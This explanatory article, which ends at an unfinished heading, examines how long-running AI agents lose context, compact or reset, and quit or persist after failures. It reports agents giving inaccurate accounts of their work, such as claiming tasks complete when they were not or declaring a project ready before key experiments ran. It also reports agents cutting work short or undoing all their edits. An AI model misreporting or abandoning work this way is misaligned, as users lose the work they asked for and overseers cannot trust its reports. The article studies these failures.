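# When long-horizon AI agents abandon partial work and start over

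## What does an agent give up when it starts over?

An AI agent is a language model that calls tools and reads the results in a loop until it stops. Programmers use agents to fix bugs and migrate old code, and researchers have begun to use them to run whole experiments. The work can take minutes or days. Partway through, an agent may discard its work and start over, or the software around it may force it to. How much this sets the agent back depends on which parts of the work are lost, because the work is stored in more than one place.

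### The loop and its limits

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the cycle inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The software builds a prompt around the user's request and sends it to the model. The model replies with either a final message or a request to run a tool, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. If the reply is a tool request, the software runs the tool, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The cycle ends when the model replies with a final message. By then, most of the result may be on disk rather than in the reply, since a coding agent's main output is usually the code it has written or edited.

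The harness is the software around the model that runs the tools, manages what the model sees and sets the limits. In *How Claude Code works*, a guide to Anthropic's coding agent, a model asked to fix failing tests might run the tests, read the errors, search for the relevant files, read and edit them, and run the tests again. If the tests still fail, the model repeats the loop. A step is one pass through the loop. A run is one attempt at a task, from the first step to the last (papers also call it a trajectory or a rollout).

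All attempts at a task in a run share one budget, which limits the total steps, tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes), time or money they may use. A second attempt therefore gets only what the first has left.

Most measurements of restarts come from coding agents, and many use SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues from 12 open-source Python projects. The agent sees the issue and the code, and succeeds only if its change passes hidden tests. OpenAI helped create the set but has stopped reporting scores on it. Its explanation, *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), reports material faults in 59.4% of 138 problems that one of OpenAI's models did not solve consistently. It also reports that every frontier model tested had memorized details of some tasks.

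The research group Epoch AI runs the same benchmark with a token budget. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* allows 2 million tokens of new reading and writing, plus 20 million tokens that the model rereads from a cache. The cached allowance is larger because the harness sends the whole conversation again at every step. Epoch's standard harness shows the model its remaining budget after each turn. Once a run passes either limit, the model has to submit its code as it stands.

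That growing conversation runs into a second limit, the context window, the amount of text a model can take into account at once. The window must hold both input and output, and Bolin warns that an agent making hundreds of tool calls could exhaust it within a single request. For two models released in September 2026, the window is 1,050,000 tokens in the documentation for OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* and 1 million in that for Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1*. Some tasks need more. Anthropic describes long-running work by the earlier Claude Fable 5 that spans millions of tokens. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes another long job, a 30-hour formalization of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

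*An Architecture for Long-Horizon Agents* (Nijkamp, Pakhomov and colleagues, 2026) describes an even longer campaign, run at Salesforce over ten days, in which an agent reproduced a published result in reinforcement learning. A timer started the agent's main session 211 times, and its context was reset 47 times, with each reset discarding the old conversation and starting a new one from files. Nijkamp and colleagues argue that a task this long outlasts any context window, any computer process and any person's attention span. They acknowledge that this is one campaign, but the arithmetic behind their argument does not depend on it.

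Larger context windows postpone the problem but don't remove it, partly because recall worsens before the window is full. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* describes "context rot", a gradual decline in how accurately a model recalls information as the number of tokens in its window grows. This is partly due to the transformer architecture these models use. Every token can attend to every other, so *n* tokens make *n*² pairs, and the model tracks them less well as they multiply.

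As the context window fills, harnesses mainly rely on compaction, which replaces the earlier part of the conversation with a summary so that the same run can continue. Codex compacts automatically once the token count passes a threshold. Claude Code has the model write the summary. According to Anthropic, the model keeps design decisions, unresolved bugs and implementation details, drops redundant tool output, and continues with the summary and the five files it opened most recently.

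When an agent compacts its context, nobody knows which details later steps will need. OpenAI acknowledges in its announcement of *GPT-6 Astra* that each compaction can leave out why a fix failed. OpenAI also introduced an experimental alternative with that model, in which the agent keeps notes across context windows and can search earlier windows. A context reset is more drastic than compaction because it clears the conversation. It keeps the files, and the model usually starts from a handoff note.

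### Three places where the work is

A compacted or cleared conversation leaves every file where it was. Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRewind*, a system that lets agents return to earlier points in a run, write this separation down formally. At step *t* the agent has a context $c_t$ (roughly, the conversation so far) and its environment has a state $s_t$. Then

$$u_t \sim \pi(c_t), \qquad (s_{t+1}, o_{t+1}) = \mathcal{T}(s_t, u_t), \qquad c_{t+1} = \mathcal{U}(c_t, u_t, o_{t+1}).$$

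The model $\pi$ chooses its next action $u_t$ from the context alone. The action changes the environment and yields an observation $o_{t+1}$, such as the output of a command, and the harness adds both the action and the observation to the context. The model's only information about the environment therefore comes from these observations. If a file changes and no observation shows the change, the context is out of date. An early mistake also carries over into later contexts and later states of the environment, and an agent that can't return to an earlier state has to correct it through further actions.

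To describe what starting over changes, we can divide the agent's environment into the workspace and the outside world. The workspace is the files and running processes on the machine where the agent works. The outside world is everything its actions reach beyond that machine, such as a company database or a sent email. Whoever runs the harness can wipe the workspace and set it up again, but nobody can unsend the email. The conversation, which holds what the agent has read, tried and ruled out, is a third kind of state. A run can lose any one of the three and keep the other two.

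The conversation is the easiest thing for an agent to lose. When a user closes Claude Code and opens a new session in the same folder, the edits are still there, but the context window is fresh. The agent finds half-finished code and, unless someone left notes, no record of why it looks that way.

An agent can lose its workspace but keep its conversation history. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, about a hosted service for long-running agents, describes a first design that put the session log, the harness and the agent's working environment in one container, an isolated environment on a server. When the container failed, the session was lost. Anthropic's engineers then moved the log and the harness out of the container. After that, when a container failed, the model received an error message from a tool, and the harness could start a new container from a standard recipe. The model still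 had its history, though any file that existed only in the old container would be gone. If the harness crashed, a new one could read the log and resume from the last event.

Claude Code offers the same separation as a menu. A user who wants to go back can restore the code, the conversation, or both, as Anthropic documents. Restoring only the code leaves the model with a conversation that describes edits no longer on disk. Restoring only the conversation does the opposite, and the model meets edits that it has no record of making. (The menu also misses some changes, notably those that the agent made through shell commands.)

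One wrong command can empty a production database while leaving every file and every message in the conversation intact. The more common problem is probably that an agent's effects on the outside world remain after it starts over. Anthropic warns that its checkpoints, the saved states a user can return to, cannot cover actions on databases, other companies' services or deployed software. The system from Zhuang and colleagues has nearly the same limit, since it restores only the folder of files and not running processes. Suppose an agent posts a reply to a customer and then starts over with a clean conversation. The reply remains, but the agent has no record of it and may well send a second one.

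### From carrying on to quitting

Suppose a coding agent has used 40 of its 100 allowed steps. Half its tests pass, and it has tried two fixes for the rest, both of which failed. Its diff, the list of lines it has changed, mixes edits the solution needs with edits from an abandoned approach. Whether it continues or starts over, it has 60 steps left.

The agent has roughly seven options, here in order of how much they discard.

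| Action | What survives at step 40 | What goes |
|---|---|---|
| Carry on | The diff, the passing tests, the whole conversation | Nothing, and the tangle stays too |
| Repair in place | The conversation and the useful edits | The edits that the agent undoes by hand, and the steps this takes |
| Roll back to a checkpoint, say at step 25 | Files and conversation as they stood at step 25 | Edits and findings from the last 15 steps, except what a note carries over |
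| Reset the context, keep the files | The diff, the passing tests, a handoff note | The reasoning behind the diff, and why the two fixes failed, unless the note covers them |
| Restart cold | The task and the original code | The diff, the passing tests, the conversation |
| Delete and rebuild the environment | The task, and any code with a copy elsewhere | All of the above, plus installed packages, running processes and any file without a copy |
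| Quit | The diff as it stands, and 60 unspent steps | The chance to finish |

The order is only approximate. A rollback to step 25 discards fifteen steps of both files and conversation, whereas a context reset discards forty steps of conversation and no files. Which one loses more depends on whether the files or the conversation hold more of what is worth keeping. In the example, the files contain both the progress and the tangle, while the conversation contains the lesson of the two failed fixes. A context reset with a poor note would therefore keep the tangle and lose the explanation of it. A cold restart clears the tangle, but the new run may spend many of its sixty steps on the same two fixes.

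A warm restart is meant to avoid that by giving the new attempt something from the old one, such as its edits or lessons. Zhuang and colleagues tested one such strategy, which returns the environment to its initial state and puts the experience of earlier attempts into the new context. Whether any kind of restart is better than continuing depends on how likely the agent is to succeed from its current state, compared with a fresh attempt limited to sixty steps.

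On a benchmark, a cold restart is nearly the same as deleting the working folder, because each attempt usually gets its own container that holds nothing else. The difference matters on a person's own computer, where the folder may hold files that the agent did not write and cannot recreate, so deleting it can destroy more than the agent's own work.

How much an agent loses by starting over depends on who would have received the unfinished work and how they would have valued it. On SWE-bench Verified, a change that passes half the hidden tests scores the same as no change. The benchmark that Zhuang and colleagues built gives credit for unfinished work. It checks an ordered list of *n* requirements and records both success or failure and $\ell/n$, where $\ell$ is the number of requirements met before the first failure. A human programmer might value half a solution at more or less than this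 fraction, since somebody still has to sort out the unfinished changes.

### Who decides

Any agent that can run shell commands can discard its work by reverting or deleting files. AgentRewind makes the choice explicit by adding "rewind" to the agent's actions. When the agent judges that it can get no further, it picks a checkpoint from a list of short descriptions and writes a note that it will keep after rewinding, for instance on which hypotheses turned out false.

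A separate model or rule, called a monitor, can make the judgment instead by watching the run and raising an alarm when it predicts failure. Nijkamp and colleagues used something close to both kinds of monitor. Each experiment in their campaign had a stopping rule, written before it began, which the main session applied each time it resumed. A reviewer model that was not part of the conversation also read the plans and evidence, partly to identify what should be stopped.

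The harness mostly acts on counts, compacting the conversation at a threshold and ending the run at a limit, whatever the state of the work. Zhuang and colleagues' harness stopped a run when the same requirement was the first to fail in five submissions in a row. The watchdog in the Salesforce campaign restarted dead sessions from their last saved state, but halted after repeated restarts. Such rules can also force a partial restart that nobody chose. If the agent in the example carries on and the harness compacts the conversation at step 41, the reasons for the two failed fixes may disappear while the agent is still working on a third.

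Finally, users can interrupt the agent. In Claude Code, a user can stop the agent with a keypress, or type a correction that the model reads before its next step while the agent keeps working. That works when someone is at the keyboard, but in the Salesforce campaign the person in charge checked in once a day, and the agent escalated 25 questions in ten days. Everything else was left to the agent and to rules written beforehand.

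## Why do agents cut work short when they think they are running out of context?

An agent may stop well before it runs out of steps if the model acts as though its context window is nearly full. Engineers at Anthropic saw this in Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025. In a post about building whole applications with agents, Anthropic describes models that start wrapping up too early as they approach what they treat as their context limit. The post calls this "context anxiety", a term that here refers only to the behavior. Nolan (2025), in *‘I think you’re testing me’*, reports that Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, also found that the model began summarizing its work unprompted and making quicker decisions near the limit. It sometimes cut corners or left tasks unfinished even with ample room left.

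### Two remedies, one of which worked

In Anthropic's tests, Sonnet 4.5 handled long tasks well with context resets and a structured handoff that gave the next agent the state of the work and the next steps. Compaction alone, the usual remedy for a filling context window, was not enough. According to Anthropic, the tendency to wrap up early can persist after compaction because the same agent continues, while a reset starts a new agent with a fresh context. The post gives no success rates for either remedy.

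It also leaves open what persists through compaction. One plausible candidate is the summary, which the model writes when the window is nearly full. A model that has already begun to wrap up may well describe the work there as nearly done.

In some harnesses, compaction is almost a reset with an automatic handoff note. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo and the Codex Team, 2025) reports that when Codex compacts, it has the model summarize the conversation, clears the context and starts again with the summary as the first message. The larger difference is probably that a compacted session relies on the summary, while a new session can check the work itself. Anthropic's guide to prompting its Claude 4 models suggests that developers consider a new context window instead of compaction, because Sonnet 4.5 is very good at working out the state of a project from its files. The guide recommends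 telling the new session to read the progress notes, test records and version history, and to run a basic test before it builds anything.

Resets add tokens, delay and complexity to every run, and they fail if the handoff leaves out something the next agent needs. Anthropic's engineers therefore removed them when the company's next large model, Claude Opus 4.5, made them unnecessary. According to the post on building applications, Opus 4.5 "largely removed" the behavior, and the new harness ran each build as one continuous session with automatic compaction. A second account from Anthropic makes the stronger claim that, with the same harness on Opus 4.5, the behavior was "gone" and the resets had become "dead weight". Neither account explains what had changed in the model or whether anyone had trained it to avoid the behavior.

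Newer models still sometimes cut work short, though this now seems rare. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5*, a guide to a 2026 model, warns that in very long sessions the model occasionally suggests a new session, offers to summarize and hand off, or trims its work. The most common trigger is a harness that shows the model a countdown of its remaining tokens. Anthropic advises developers to hide the count where they can, and otherwise to add a line telling the model that it has plenty of context left. The guide does not cover the later Fable 5.1 and 5.2.

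This nearly reverses what Anthropic said when Sonnet 4.5 came out, which was that the model's running token count, updated after every tool call, helps prevent it from abandoning tasks prematurely. Both pieces of advice can be right, since a count may help a model that would otherwise overrun and hurt one that tends to stop early. But developers who show a count can't assume it is harmless. The budget count in Epoch AI's harness tracks a spending allowance, not free space in the context window, but if models react to it the same way, some of those runs may end sooner than they need to.

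### Finishing early, backing out and losing the thread

Users tend to describe several different failures as "the agent ran out of context". These failures leave the work in very different states, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

An agent that finishes early leaves the files as they are, as the agent in the running example would if it quit at step 40. The edits survive, and someone can continue from them later, provided the agent has not reported the job as complete. This is the best documented of the three outcomes, because Anthropic and Cognition both observed it in Sonnet 4.5 and Anthropic still warns of it in Fable 5.

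Agents may also stop early because they imagine some other limit, such as time. In *How to get Codex-5.1-Max to finish long tasks?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a single user reports asking Codex to fix every problem that two code checkers had found, more than 20 in all. Codex replied that it could not finish "in the time we have", although there was no time limit. After the user told it so, it eventually kept going until the task was done.

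Some early stops have no evident link to any limit. Anthropic's guide to Fable 5 also describes the model ending its turn deep into a long session after announcing a command but not running it. Replying "continue" is enough to restart it.

Backing out is more destructive, because the agent undoes its unfinished edits before it stops, so the next session starts from the original code. The evidence for this is one programmer's blog post, *Growing code*, in which 0x4d44 describes a week of work with Codex and Sonnet 4.5 and remarks that the agents sometimes "hit limits and back out all their work". The post later discusses both context windows and weekly usage caps, so those limits may not have been context limits.

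An agent that expects to be cut off has some reason to back out its changes and return the code to a working state, because a half-applied change can be worse than none. In a different Codex problem, Tibo and the Codex Team found reports of the model deleting and re-creating a file when it could not apply an edit. An interruption between those two actions would leave the file missing. The agent would lose less by saving its unfinished edits before backing them out, and Anthropic's guide to the Claude 4 models includes a sample prompt warning the agent not to run out of context with significant uncommitted work.

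If the summary made during compaction leaves out something the agent needs, the agent continues but repeats work or pursues the wrong goal. Tibo and the Codex Team report that in OpenAI's own tests, performance falls as the number of compactions in a session rises. They changed Codex to avoid summaries of summaries and added a warning that recommends starting new conversations. Their report gives no figures and doesn't separate repeated work from other kinds of error.

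In another forum thread, *Codex got stuck in a 9-hour loop*, a user reports leaving Codex running overnight and losing a week's usage allowance. When the user resumed the task in the same chat, they watched the agent think, compress its context and think again without making the requested changes. Nobody watched the overnight run, so the nine-hour loop is an inference from this second attempt.

These failures need different remedies. Hiding the token count might stop an agent from finishing early, but it can't restore a detail that a summary has dropped. To recover such a detail, the model in Anthropic's hosted service can reread the events in the session log that led up to a particular action. Resets can relieve the pressure to finish, but each one also risks making the agent lose track of what it was doing.

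### Agents that fell idle

Agents can also become less active during long sessions without any sign that they think they are running out of context. In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) had coding agents control a body on a simulated island, with no task beyond being curious. The main experiment used thirteen agents, each running Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code for thirty hours. Whenever an agent ended its turn, the software prompted it to continue.

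Compaction kept the sessions within the window, but after a few hours the agents became less active and often fell into idling loops. Cloos and colleagues found that resetting the session every hour helped. Five minutes before each reset, the software prompted the agent to update its memory files. The next session received one file of knowledge and techniques in full, along with a one-line summary of each past event.

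The agents retained what they had learned across these resets. After thirty hours they generally did better than inexperienced agents on four measurable goals, such as building a tall tower in a fixed time. When the researchers deleted the notes on a technique, the agents did worse on the task that needed it.

The result seems at odds with Anthropic's decision to drop resets for Opus 4.5, an earlier model. The most likely reason is that the agents on the island had no assigned task, so they may have had little reason to keep going after compaction. An agent with failing tests, by contrast, has something to return to. Repeated prompts to continue could also have caused loops, which the system prompt warned the agents about.

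The published runs also don't isolate the effect of clearing the conversation, because the island returned to its original state at the same hourly mark. Cloos and colleagues don't report how much agents idled with and without resets, and some agents still idled under the hourly schedule. After finishing a spiral galaxy made of blocks, one agent answered successive prompts with a single dot. The study is a reason to watch for idleness in long sessions, but it is weak evidence about how often coding agents need a reset.

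### Is the pressure real?

Whether an agent has room to finish depends on three quantities. Let $L$ be the size of the context window, $n_t$ the tokens already in it at step $t$, and $m_t$ the tokens the agent still needs. Without compaction, the work fits if

$$m_t \le L - n_t.$$

If a conversation fills 170,000 tokens of a 200,000-token window and the remaining fix needs 20,000, the fix fits with 10,000 to spare. A model will still stop early if it estimates the remaining space at 15,000 tokens, or if it estimates the space correctly but puts the fix at 40,000.

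According to Nolan, Cognition found that Sonnet 4.5 consistently underestimated how many tokens it had left ($L - n_t$), and that its estimates were very precise but wrong. When Cognition enabled a 1-million-token window but capped use at 200,000 tokens, the model went back to working normally. It had reason to expect far more space than it could use, which suggests that its behavior depended on the limit it believed it had, not on how full the window was.

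This test was informal. Nolan's account includes no error rates, and the larger mode may have differed in other ways. Neither company's account explains why a model that receives a token count after every tool call would get the number wrong.

Measurements of how many tokens a task needs come from puzzles. In *Lost in Context*, Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues (2026) gave six models the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks between pegs. With $n$ disks, the shortest solution takes $2^n - 1$ moves, and the models had to write out every move. A judge model flagged reasoning that included concerns about the answer being too long to write. After each attempt, the model being tested estimated how many tokens its solution contained.

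The estimates were about 24% too high where the judge found such worry and about 19% too low elsewhere. Among attempts by the same model at the same number of disks, accuracy was about 15 percentage points lower when the worry was present, and correct answers were 54% longer.

These estimates are for a finished answer, so they measure how well a model judges length, not how well it forecasts the work ahead or tracks its remaining context. The puzzle failures also seem to differ from the behavior Anthropic and Cognition saw. Only 10.7% of Sonnet 4.5's failures involved giving up because of length, compared with 73.4% for the older Claude Sonnet 3.7, even though context anxiety became well known through Sonnet 4.5.

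Some of the worry was also justified. Igbinedion and colleagues describe every puzzle as within the models' output limits, but by their own figures the largest one exceeds the limit for the Claude models. Twelve disks need 4,095 moves, which take about 102,000 tokens at the roughly 25 tokens per move they report for Claude models. They set the limit for both Claude models at 64,000 tokens, so a Claude model was correct to decline to write out that solution.

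It is also unclear how many failures the worry caused. The researchers fine-tuned a smaller open model on successful reasoning that contained no worry. On seven-disk puzzles, the share of attempts with detected worry fell from 63% to 34%, but the number solved rose only from 1 to 2 out of 30. On five-disk puzzles, the number solved rose from 23 to 25. At least in that model, much of the worry seems to have occurred on puzzles it could not solve anyway.

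What happens when an agent's context window fills up depends largely on the harness. If the model has to submit when its budget runs out, as on Epoch AI's benchmark, it can be sensible to slow down and tidy up. If the harness compacts the context automatically, the run continues, and Anthropic's guide to the Claude 4 models recommends telling the model so. Compaction can still lose details, so an agent near the limit has good reason to save its progress and write down what it has ruled out, but little reason to stop.

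## After repeated failures, do agents quit too early or persist too long?

At step 40, the agent in the running example has sixty steps left, but two of its fixes have failed. It could quit too early by dropping an approach that needed only one more correction, or persist too long by spending the remaining steps on an approach that can't work. The better choice depends on what the agent could still achieve in those sixty steps, regardless of how many it has already used.

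People often let what they have already put into a task influence whether they continue, which is the sunk-cost fallacy. Escalation of commitment means continuing to invest in a failing course of action for this reason, and it tends to be strongest in people who chose that course themselves. An agent can also persist for other reasons. It may not detect that an approach has failed, or it may simply be repeating the pattern of its recent actions. Persistence alone is therefore weak evidence of a sunk-cost effect.

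### Sunk costs in business vignettes

*Getting out of the Big-Muddy* (Barkett, Long and Kröger, 2025) adapted a classic escalation experiment for OpenAI's o4-mini and ran 6,500 trials in four studies. In the first study, the model played a financial executive who invested $10 million in one of two company divisions, saw how that division had done after five years, and then split another $20 million between the two. In half the trials, a predecessor had made the first investment instead.

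People in the original experiment were most likely to escalate when the failing division was their own choice. The model did the opposite, giving a failing division an average of $4.65 million if it had picked that division itself and $5.18 million if the predecessor had. Successful divisions got more than $14 million either way.

In the second study, the model advised a vice president who had made the first investment. When the division had failed, the model rejected most plans, whichever way the money was going. It never supported reinvesting in the failed division in 500 trials, but it also supported moving the money to the other division in only 12.6% of trials. Its refusal to reinvest therefore may not show resistance to escalation.

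Escalation was high in the other two studies. In one, two copies of the model escalated in 99.2% of trials when they discussed the investment as peers, compared with 46.2% when one decided and the other only advised. In the last study, the model played a finance executive who had championed a declining division for over two decades, and it gave that division 69% of a $50 million budget on average.

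The prompt for that last study also gave the executive a divorce, a child's tuition to pay and stock options tied to the division. Those options are a financial reason to favor the division, so a model that favors it may just be playing the part well. The result from peer discussion is harder to dismiss, though it comes from a single model released in April 2025.

A later study, *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026), found no sunk-cost effect in any condition when it gave investment vignettes to gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI. In people, past investment raises the rate of continuing by about 35 percentage points. The prompts either named the psychological effect under test or presented the task as routine, and they used either the textbook scenario or invented projects that the model was unlikely to have seen in training. Bose also varied the model's personality with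 a one-sentence description.

The same model did reproduce another famous effect when the prompt named it. In Asch's conformity experiment, a group gives an obviously wrong answer before the subject responds. The model agreed with the group in 83.3% of trials when the prompt named the experiment, and in none when it did not. Naming sunk cost had no similar effect, which makes the null result more convincing, at least for this model and this kind of task.

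### Dead ends in live searches

Agents that use tools are more likely to persist. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (Xiao and Yu, 2026) tested search agents on questions about fictional people and organizations. Each answer required a chain of four documents, and a second chain led to an organization unrelated to the answer. Before each run, the researchers filled the agent's history with 0, 2, 5 or 10 searches along the wrong chain. The agent then had 12 tool calls of its own. The researchers counted it as having switched strategy if at least one of its own searches returned mostly documents from the right chain.

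A long history might reduce switching just by being long. Xiao and Yu therefore also tested a neutral history of ten searches, which had the same format and nearly the same length but returned unrelated documents. All nine models that completed this comparison switched in every trial with no history, and eight still did so after the neutral history.

The effect of ten dead-end searches varied by model. MiniMax M2.5 still switched every time. In seven models, the switch rate was 3.6 to 17.4 percentage points lower than after the neutral history, including 8 points lower for Claude Sonnet 5 and 15 for Claude Opus 5. Qwen3-Next dropped much further. It switched in 100% of trials with no history, 87% after the neutral history and 23.5% after the dead ends. Two dead-end steps were enough to cause a large drop.

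The controls suggest that this is not a sunk-cost effect. The neutral history used just as many steps, so the amount of past effort can't explain the difference. In another comparison, Xiao and Yu described identical past work as either the agent's own or a previous assistant's, and they detected no difference in any of ten models. If personal responsibility drove the persistence, as it seems to in people, agents should have persisted longer when the work was described as their own.

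A simpler explanation is that the agent keeps searching for names it finds in the dead-end history. The prompt's instruction to continue from where the agent had left off may also have encouraged this, since following it literally would mean starting from the dead end.

Two failed fixes in an agent's history may also make its third attempt worse, even if it changes its approach. *The Cost of Failure* (2026) reports experiments that inserted or deleted failed actions in agents' histories in ALFWorld, a simulated household where agents carry out chores through text commands. Keeping the failures lowered later success by more than the added length could explain.

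In an exploratory test without fabricated history, Xiao and Yu rigged the agent's first five searches to favor the dead end. Among trials in which the agent made a later, unrigged search, Claude Haiku 4.5 switched in 49% and MiniMax M2.5 in 99%, the lowest and highest rates. But many runs ended before that point. Qwen3-Next reached an unrigged search in only 12.5% of its trials, but it nearly always switched in those. A run that ends with an answer from the dead end is hard to classify, because the agent has both persisted with a bad lead and stopped searching too soon.

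### Agents that judge correctly and carry on

An agent may persist because it misjudges the evidence, or because its judgment doesn't affect what it does next. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) separated these possibilities in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* by using a search tool they could break. Agents had eight actions to answer a question that required two facts. When the tool was broken, it returned paragraphs from unrelated questions.

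After each result, the researchers copied the conversation and asked the model in the copy whether the result was useful, so the question could not influence the agent's run. The models called the broken tool's results useless 97–100% of the time. Yet after five such judgments in a row, five of the seven agents each stopped and gave an answer on at most 7% of questions.

Claude Haiku 4.5 often persisted too long, when it could already have answered correctly from what it knew. On 284 questions it got five useless results in a row, and it chose to answer only one of those questions at that point. When the researchers forced it to answer then, it got 114 right.

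The basic prompt didn't mention the limit of eight actions or explain that an unanswered question counted as wrong, so the agents had no stated reason to stop. Zhang and colleagues then tried prompts that included both facts. Three small open models answered more often, but mostly on the last possible action. Doubling the limit moved those answers from the eighth action to the sixteenth without improving success. Adding a stopping rule to the prompt only partly worked.

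Enforcing the rule in the harness worked better. After the agent judged five results in a row useless, the harness allowed it only to answer. Haiku's average success rose from 50.1% to 59.8%. That average included conditions in which the tool recovered after one to three failures, so the gain did not come merely from favoring early exits. Without prompting, only Claude Sonnet 5 based its decisions to stop even partly on the evidence.

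In another test, the agents could also use a second, slower search tool, which is closer to the choice between continuing and changing approach. Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B switched to it after the first useless result. By its fourth action, Llama-3.1-8B had switched tools on only 17% of questions, and its success rate fell to 5%, from 50% when the main tool worked.

These experiments suggest why agents behave differently in vignettes and in live tool use. A vignette presents the past investment and the results together, then asks for a decision. In a live run, nobody asks the agent whether to stop, and it has to produce a different action after a series of similar ones. The side question in Zhang and colleagues' experiment resembles a short vignette, and the models answered it well at the same step where they sent another useless query. A good score on a vignette may therefore be a poor guide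 to what an agent will do after several failed commands.

The vignettes also resemble text in the models' training data, and they involve imaginary money, whereas an agent may not be told that a tool call uses up money or anything else. Neither search study tested o4-mini or gpt-oss-120B, the two models given the investment vignettes, so differences between models may explain some of the disagreement.

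### People and models in the same game

People aren't reliably good at deciding when to stop either. In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) compared people with five language models in a fishing game. In each round, the player is offered crab, octopus and fish, and adds one of them to a net. A net can hold only one kind, so switching to another empties it, much as a cold restart discards an agent's edits. A full net earns a point. Because the offers drift and sometimes jump, abandoning a half-full net is often the better choice.

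The researchers calculated each player's indifference point, which is how much better abandoning the net had to be before the player was equally likely to abandon it or keep filling it. It is zero for an ideal player, positive for one that persists too long and negative for one that switches too soon. The calculation already accounts for what the player loses by emptying the net.

| Player | Mean indifference point | Mean number of nets filled |
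|---|---|---|
| People | 3.17 | 38.63 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.49 | 38.95 |
| Qwen3 32B | 2.67 | 34.08 |
| GPT-5 | 4.55 | 36.67 |
| Centaur, a model trained on psychology experiments | −1.68 | 20.07 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Too few switches to calculate | Fewer than people |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 abandoned its first choice in only 10 of 40 games, and just once in each of those. Centaur switched too often and filled about half as many nets as people did. Qwen3 32B persisted about as much as people did but filled fewer nets, partly because it chose worse alternatives when it switched.

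An earlier study using a version of this game, *Goal commitment is supported by vmPFC through selective attention*, attributes human persistence to attention, which narrows around the current goal and makes people less sensitive to attractive alternatives, particularly as they near the goal. (The vmPFC is a region at the front of the brain.) Nobody has shown that the models persist for the same reason. Molinaro and colleagues point out that the match between Gemini and people might come from training, since the human data were public.

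The decision is also easier in the game than it is for a coding agent. A player sees the current value of every alternative in each round, while an agent with a failing fix has to guess whether a different fix would work.

### Giving up after one bad result

The best-known complaint that agents quit too early comes from people who build automated research systems. *AGON* (Sun, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which agents take a short topic description, propose ideas, run experiments and write papers. The system was used for about three months in more than ten scientific fields. The paper reports that when a first experiment returned a negative result, the system would conclude that the idea was infeasible and stop. A human researcher would suspect a bug first, because first experiments rarely work.

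The system's builders observed this behavior but didn't measure it. They don't report how many ideas the system dropped, how many of those would have worked, or which of the several models they used was responsible. They attribute the behavior to a lack of motivation, but the system may have overestimated what one failed experiment can show. The paper is also inconsistent about how easy the problem is to catch. One table lists it as visible and fixable by having another agent review the work, while another lists it among failures that no agent in the system can notice.

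Still, agents might plausibly drop a sound idea because a bug made it fail. Suppose, purely for illustration, that half of all ideas are sound, that a sound idea fails its first test 80% of the time because of bugs, and that a bad idea always fails. An idea that has just failed then still has a 44% chance of being sound. Dropping it immediately would be wasteful unless finding the bug would take a lot of work.

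A single failure can stop agents in ordinary tool use as well. *ComplexMCP* (2026), a benchmark with a large set of interdependent software tools, describes models that abort a task after a temporary tool error. Retrying the same call might be enough in such a case, so an agent would be overreacting if it changed strategy, and even more so if it quit.

Sun and colleagues also saw the system persist too long. When an approach gave mediocre results, the system kept training with the same features, algorithm and settings until a person repeatedly ordered it to explore alternatives. In other cases, a series of abandoned attempts led the system to wait for a human decision it didn't need, which once wasted a whole night of computing time, or to declare the project ready to write up before key experiments were finished. The same system could drop a new idea after one failure and keep using a familiar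 method after many. One possible reason is that only a clearly negative result prompts the system to judge whether an approach works.

### Runs that end early without giving up

Studies of long tasks have firmer numbers on early stopping, but most of these stops don't seem to be reactions to failure. *Long-Horizon Scaling* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 665 runs by seven models on AutoLab, a set of 36 research-engineering tasks with budgets of 2 to 12 hours. Agents ended 66% of the runs themselves, typically after about a third of the allowed time. On FrontierSWE, a benchmark of software tasks with a 20-hour limit, 77% of runs ended early. Its records don't include a reason, but nearly all of these runs ended soon after the agent submitted work for grading.

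The models differed widely on AutoLab. GPT-5.5 ended 97% of its own runs and Gemini 3.1 Pro ended 87%, and each typically used only 21% of the budget. GLM-5.2 ended 38% and typically used all of its time.

Zheng and colleagues found that agents were less likely to stop the longer they went without improvement. Among runs of the same model on the same task at the same point in the budget, each doubling of the time since the last improvement cut the odds of stopping by about 41% on AutoLab and 35% on FrontierSWE. The relationship disappeared once the researchers controlled for how recently the agent had submitted work. Agents stopped because they had just submitted something, whether or not it had improved their score. In 87% of the AutoLab runs that agents ended themselves, the agent claimed in its final message that the work was complete.

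Many of these stops came too soon. After one run stopped, runs that kept working from a similar score, with the same model and task, gained another 4.8 points out of 100 on AutoLab and 7.2 on FrontierSWE by the deadline. The researchers did not make the stopped runs continue, so those runs might not have gained as much. The comparison also doesn't show whether extra time is better spent continuing or starting over.

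Other benchmarks show a similar mix of causes. In 97 of 154 failures on DeployBench, which Sun and colleagues cite, the agent ended the run after checking a weaker target than the task required. *BABA-Bench* (2026), which tests agents that handle long cases on behalf of patients, reports that all 87 incomplete runs by Gemini 3.7 Flash ended before the action limit. Across the benchmark, only 3% of early finishes contained no work at all.

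Those agents mostly lacked a correct plan. When *BABA-Bench* supplied a verified route through each case, a Gemini Flash model's success rate rose from 29.8% to 91.5%. Telling such an agent what remains to be done would probably help more than telling it to be more persistent.

Agents sometimes fail because they run out of time. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026) gives agents 90 minutes for each of 46 command-line tasks and counts those that exit early separately from those still working when time runs out. It concludes that agents often take many correct steps but can't turn them into a finished product in time. Some of the agents that timed out may well have persisted with a poor approach, but a timeout alone doesn't show that they did.

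### Switching ideas too often

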